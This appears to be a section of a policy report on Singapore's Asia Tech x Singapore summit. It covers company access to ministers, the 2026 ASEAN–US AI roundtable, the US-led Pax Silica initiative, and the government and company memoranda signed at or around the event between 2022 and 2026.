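Four EU members attended the roundtable in 2023, and Ireland and Britain sent ministers to the summit in 2025. IMDA's short list of regions for 2026 omits Europe, although Estonia's economy ministry had received the ministers' programme in April. The organisers name no Gulf government, but the same list includes "the Middle East", which could refer to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, or to neither.

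### How companies reach officials

Technology executives have spoken publicly at every edition since 2023. IMDA announced regional heads from Microsoft and Google as speakers in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, in 2024. Speeches give companies less opportunity for discussion than closed sessions do.

Some companies run such sessions themselves. In 2025 AWS held an invitation-only event on "best practices in AI policy frameworks", where it also introduced its programme to spread AI among businesses. Google's 90-minute session was about AI in science, health and climate, and OpenAI's was about talking museum exhibits, so not every company came to discuss regulation. Asia Tech x Singapore doesn't say which officials attended. The timetable suggests that some had to choose between the AWS event and the small states'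 meeting with Teo, because the last half-hour of the AWS event overlapped with that meeting in the same hotel.

Other sessions bring officials and companies together. The investment company Temasek and the AI testing firm Resaro invited about 30 people from industry, government, universities and civil society to discuss how to check AI systems, and promised to publish a report. The Digital Frontier Forum is larger and more commercial. IMDA expected over 100 technology leaders, investors and officials to attend the closed-door 2026 forum.

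Amazon seems to have had the widest access in 2026, judging by the schedule. *Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG)* (Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, 2026), the programme for ministers, lists a two-hour "AI Standards Dialogue" with AWS, as long as the ministerial roundtable. Amazon's head of legal and global affairs, David Zapolsky, also had a half-hour interview on stage that ended just as the roundtable was due to begin.

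Amazon was also discussing business with some of the same governments. Its satellite company paid a courtesy call on Cambodia's minister, and its representatives told Quan that they were considering a very large data centre in Vietnam, according to VJST. It is not improper for a company to discuss investment and standards in the same week, but a minister listening to Amazon's views on standards may also be hoping for a data centre. Neither the agenda nor the attendance list of the standards dialogue is public.

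Neither Teo's summaries nor the visitors' readouts record a company executive attending Singapore's own ministerial roundtable. Amazon and Google met ministers on 20 May 2026 at the separate US–ASEAN meeting. ATxSummit describes its government and business roundtables together, as places where officials, industry leaders and academics talk, so it is unclear who attends which. If company employees took part in the ministerial roundtable, it was most likely in 2025, when unnamed "technical experts" briefed the ministers on safety research. These experts were probably academics who had worked on the Singapore Consensus, but Teo did not say who employed them.

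## What has been agreed or signed on the sidelines?

The best-documented meeting on the sidelines of ATxSummit is the first ASEAN–US roundtable on AI, which US under secretary Jacob Helberg hosted on 20 May 2026. An ASEAN deputy secretary-general and senior people from American companies joined the digital ministers. Russ Headlee, the State Department's senior official for cyberspace and digital policy, moderated.

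### Three accounts of one roundtable

VietnamPlus (2026) relayed the American account, a State Department statement. Helberg described Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, and US plans for joint investment in Southeast Asia. Ministers and companies also discussed research, small businesses, and how the US AI Exports Programme, which promotes American AI abroad, could help ASEAN countries develop AI policy. An export programme is an odd source of policy advice, because the United States has a commercial interest in which rules those countries adopt.

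Singapore's account, from IMDA, centres on "inclusive AI adoption". The participants discussed small businesses using AI to grow, American help with skills and technology partnerships, and "regional assurance mechanisms", which presumably means shared ways to test AI systems and show that people can trust them. IMDA does not mention Pax Silica or the export programme, although Singapore had joined Pax Silica five months earlier.

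*Minister Shares Cambodia’s Digital Advancements at ATxSG 2026* (Lim, 2026), a report by Cambodia's state news agency, focuses mainly on Cambodia. The telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, presented the country's planned AI strategy, its literacy programmes, a national data centre and a research centre for AI and data science. He said regional cooperation would speed up Cambodia's digital transformation. Lim does not report the minister's view of the American proposals.

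Each government mostly reported its own talking points. The American and Singaporean accounts overlap most clearly on help for small businesses, so that is probably the safest guess at what interested both sides.

The meeting's stated result was the launch of "The Road to 50 Years of US–ASEAN Relations", which leads up to Singapore's chairmanship of ASEAN in 2027. None of the three accounts explains what this will involve or mentions a joint statement, and the host would very likely have announced one if ASEAN's ministers had adopted it. The two sides do have a joint statement on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which ASEAN records that their leaders adopted at a separate summit in Vientiane.

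### Pax Silica and Singapore's part in it

Pax Silica covers the minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres that AI depends on. Members are meant to rely less on vulnerable suppliers and invest more in one another, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, says US officials heavily imply that the vulnerable supplier is China when they speak of "coercive dependencies".

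Singapore was one of seven founding signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. They agreed the declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, and MDDI (2025) describes it as non-binding. MDDI's permanent secretary, Chng Kai Fong, represented Singapore.

Chng met Helberg again on 21 May 2026, the day after the ASEAN roundtable, and interviewed him on the ATxSummit stage. GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026) reports his argument, which is probably close to what the ministers had heard in private. Helberg thought Southeast Asian countries would waste scarce money if they tried to build everything themselves, from chips to the most advanced models, in the name of "digital sovereignty". He wanted them to treat American and allied AI platforms as common infrastructure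 and build their own applications on top with local data. He said he would judge the policy by how many countries took up American products, and he hoped to see some movement in the figures within a year.

The obvious worry is that the owner of the infrastructure could switch it off. About a month later, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Washington later reversed the order, but Simanjuntak reports that India asked for assurances it would not happen again and European leaders cited it as a reason to depend less on American models. Teo had warned scientists about over-dependence on AI systems two days before Helberg's roundtable.

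Simanjuntak sees joining as an easy way for Singapore to stay on good terms with Washington without breaking with Beijing. Singapore trades heavily with China and lets American forces use its air and naval bases. In a 2026 survey, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said they would side with China if forced to choose, up from 47.1% a year earlier. The summit offers some support for Simanjuntak's view. In the release that describes the American roundtable, IMDA also announced a robotics testbed whose eight partner companies include two Chinese ones, Slamtec and Unitree.

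By the June summit, Singapore and the Philippines were the only ASEAN members that had signed Pax Silica, while Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia had made their own trade deals with Washington. Helberg was therefore promoting Pax Silica mostly to governments that had not joined, which may be why the Singaporean and Cambodian accounts don't mention it.

Two later texts bring Pax Silica closer to AI governance. On 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Singapore most likely signed, because Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that every member did. The statement fits Singapore's stated preference for working with industry over "top-down" rules, but is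 harder to reconcile with Teo's summary of the 2024 ministerial roundtable, in which governments agreed that regulation had to keep pace with generative AI.

On 15 November, Singapore and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They pledged to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure from theft or hostile control. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another on security and resilience. If the policy group meets, Singapore will discuss AI rules with a much smaller and more like-minded set of governments than it invites to ATxSummit.

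So far the initiative has produced more declarations than projects. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible outcomes after the June summit. It lists a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot to speed up shipping through Panama, and a proposed investment fund that would include Singapore's Temasek. Bean was still waiting for concrete investments.

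### What was signed, and where

Singapore signed none of the Pax Silica texts at ATxSummit. The table compares the dates of these and other agreements and formal dialogues with the dates of the event. It is probably incomplete, because Singapore tends to announce signings in the middle of long press releases about new products. There may also have been signings at the 2021, 2023 and 2024 editions.

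| Date | Parties | Type | AI content | At the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2022 | Brunei, Singapore | MoU | Not named; covers "emerging technologies" | On the sidelines, but at the Singapore ministry |
| 27 June 2023 | Britain, Singapore | Two MoUs | Technical standards, trustworthy uses, health research | No, three weeks later |
| 5 June 2024 | United States, Singapore | Roundtable and agreed fact sheet | Matching frameworks, safety institutes, training | No, five days later |
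| 28 May 2025 | France, Singapore | Joint statement | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | Yes |
| May 2025 | Thailand's telecoms regulator, IMDA | MoU | None reported; covers telecoms fraud | On the sidelines |
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Singapore and five others | Pax Silica Declaration | AI supply chains | No, in Washington |
| 19 May 2026 | Japan, Singapore | Dialogue, no document reported | One of four topics named | Same city and week |
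| 20 May 2026 | ASEAN, United States | Ministerial roundtable, no joint text reported | The whole agenda | On the sidelines |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI, MDDI | MoU | Skills, jobs and use of AI | Yes |
| 20 May 2026 | Google, MDDI | MoU | Use of AI, research, some safety testing | Announced there |
| 12 June 2026 | Microsoft, IMDA | MoU | AI safety and security | No, three weeks later |

### Agreements between governments

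Only one government-to-government text known to have been signed at the summit is specifically about AI governance. On 28 May 2025, the day of that year's ministerial roundtable, Teo and the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, signed a joint statement between the two countries' AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced systems. PR Newswire's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic large language model, breaks new ground* (2025) says only that the statement would "kickstart" cooperation, and TechNode Global (2025) mentions no projects or dates either.

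The summit may not have been the reason for the agreement. President Macron arrived on a state visit the next day, and on 30 May the two governments raised their relations to a "comprehensive strategic partnership", according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *State Visit by President of the French Republic Emmanuel Macron to Singapore* (2025). GovInsider's *Singapore deepens cooperation with France in AI and quantum computing* reports that Teo and Chappaz watched the presentation of technology agreements at a separate forum the same day. French and Singaporean officials had probably been preparing a batch of agreements for the visit and presented one of them at ATxSummit.

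In 2025, IMDA and Thailand's telecoms regulator signed a memorandum on telecoms fraud, and a Singaporean minister of state exchanged it with the regulator's chairman on the sidelines of ATxSG, according to PR Newswire. The agreement is not about AI, but it is the closest thing to a follow-up to the 2023 roundtable's anti-scam promise, which Thailand had joined. Nobody has publicly linked the two, and both countries had many other reasons to work on scams.

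Brunei's memorandum is broader and vaguer. The two countries would exchange knowledge on connectivity, data protection, cybersecurity, digital government and emerging technologies, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Enhancing Brunei-Singapore digital cooperation*. The ministers signed it at Teo's ministry in May 2022, the day before ATxSG opened, and The Star's *Brunei and Singapore enhance digital cooperation* counts it among the event's side activities. Emerging technologies could include AI, but the signing came six months before ChatGPT's release, and the signatories may not have had AI in mind.

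Japan and Singapore held their first Digital Cooperation Dialogue on 19 May 2026, the same day as the ATxSummit dinner. Imagawa Takuo, a Japanese vice-minister, and Foo Chi Hsia, the second most senior official in Teo's ministry, led the delegations. They discussed digital infrastructure, online safety, quantum-safe technology and AI, and companies from both countries presented joint projects. *Results of First Singapore-Japan Digital Cooperation Dialogue* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the two sides agreed to keep working together but mentions no document. It traces the dialogue to a March statement by the two countries' leaders and does not mention ATxSummit.

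### Agreements with companies

The agreements with companies are more specific than those with governments, at least about money and staff. On 20 May 2026 the ministry signed its first memorandum with OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million to Singapore. According to MDDI, the agreement has three parts:

- OpenAI will open an applied AI lab, its first outside the United States, and expand it to more than 200 jobs "in the next few years". Its engineers will help Singaporean organisations put AI to work in public services, finance, health care and digital infrastructure.
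- It will train teachers, mid-career software engineers and other technology workers.
- It will widen access to its tools, through applications for public services, support for start-ups and workshops for small businesses.

The deal is about using AI, and only loosely about governing it. The ministry's description includes no provision for testing OpenAI's models or letting the government examine them more closely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* reports that nobody gave a timeframe for the spending, which also makes it hard to hold OpenAI to the sum.

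Google's agreement, announced the same day, renews a 2022 memorandum with the Singapore government and involves many more agencies. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) calls it both a "National AI Partnership" and an MoU, and w.media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026) reports that the parties signed it. The ministry gives no figure for Google's spending.

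Some commitments are firmer than others. Google DeepMind is training local scientists to use AI agents, but it is only "exploring" work with public hospitals on systems that would assist doctors. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026) opens with health and the life sciences, although the company lists it under "Responsibility & Safety" on its website.

The partnership does include some safety work. In August 2025, Google and three Singapore agencies started a sandbox, a controlled trial, to see how AI agents behave when they operate a web browser on someone's behalf. The tasks included testing software and applying for social assistance. The partners published their findings in a white paper alongside the new agreement. This shows that they can finish a joint project, but the trial began before the 2026 memorandum and didn't result from it. Google DeepMind is also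 working with IMDA and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, on safety tests that cover several languages and combine text with images or sound. These tests could matter a good deal in Southeast Asia if models turn out to be less safe in Malay or Thai than in English.

A third memorandum that week, which had little to do with governance, was between AI Singapore and Temus, a technology firm that Temasek set up. The two were due to agree to explore joint prototypes.

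### Agreements that missed the summit

Singapore signs digital agreements all year round, so it is easy to credit ATxSummit with agreements it had no part in without checking when and where they were signed. Singapore's MoU with Estonia dates from September 2021, two months after the Estonian president came to the first ATxSG. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with Singapore on the digital economy and emerging technologies in 2022. *Saudi Arabia Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Singapore* (2022), from the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, is dated 09/05/2022, which could mean 9 May or 5 September. Neither date falls during that year's event.

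In April 2026, the United States and the Philippines signed the pact underlying an American economic security zone in the Philippines and gave themselves two years to settle the details, according to Interaksyon's *US, Philippines to reach deal on economic security zone* (2026). Helberg discussed the zone with Reuters at ATxSummit on 21 May, so news reports from the summit could give the impression that the pact was signed there.

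Some of the agreements signed away from the summit cover AI governance more fully than those signed there. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, signed two MoUs with Teo on 27 June 2023. The one on emerging technologies commits the countries to aligning technical standards for AI, identifying trustworthy uses that others could copy, encouraging business partnerships, and studying how AI could improve health services, according to MDDI's *New UK Singapore agreements on data and emerging technologies* (2023). The other set up a regular dialogue between the governments on data rules. Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* reports that the two countries signed a further agreement in November 2024, on AI safety research, international norms and testing. In the same month, Singapore made an AI safety arrangement with the European Commission, which GovInsider's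 *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance AI safety* links to the wider network of national safety institutes.

Microsoft signed a memorandum with IMDA three weeks after the 2026 summit. Unlike OpenAI's, it is entirely about safety and security. It covers joint technical research, information sharing and a policy framework for "trusted access" (Malay Mail, 2026). If the two had signed it in May, the summit's company deals would have looked more focused on governance.

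The American case has the best evidence that promises were kept. On 5 June 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Teo led an AI roundtable with companies and officials from both countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2024), a text agreed by both governments, announced plans for their safety institutes to collaborate and for a training programme called the AI Talent Bridge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and IMDA had already matched their AI frameworks point by point and planned to do the same for generative AI.

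A year later, at ATxSummit 2025, Singapore presented a new comparison of this kind. According to PR Newswire, it matches NIST's framework with an expanded version of Singapore's testing framework that covers generative AI. Two technical agencies produced it through a bilateral channel that predated the 2024 summit. It is a small, practical example of the compatibility between national rules that ministers had encouraged at the 2023 roundtable.
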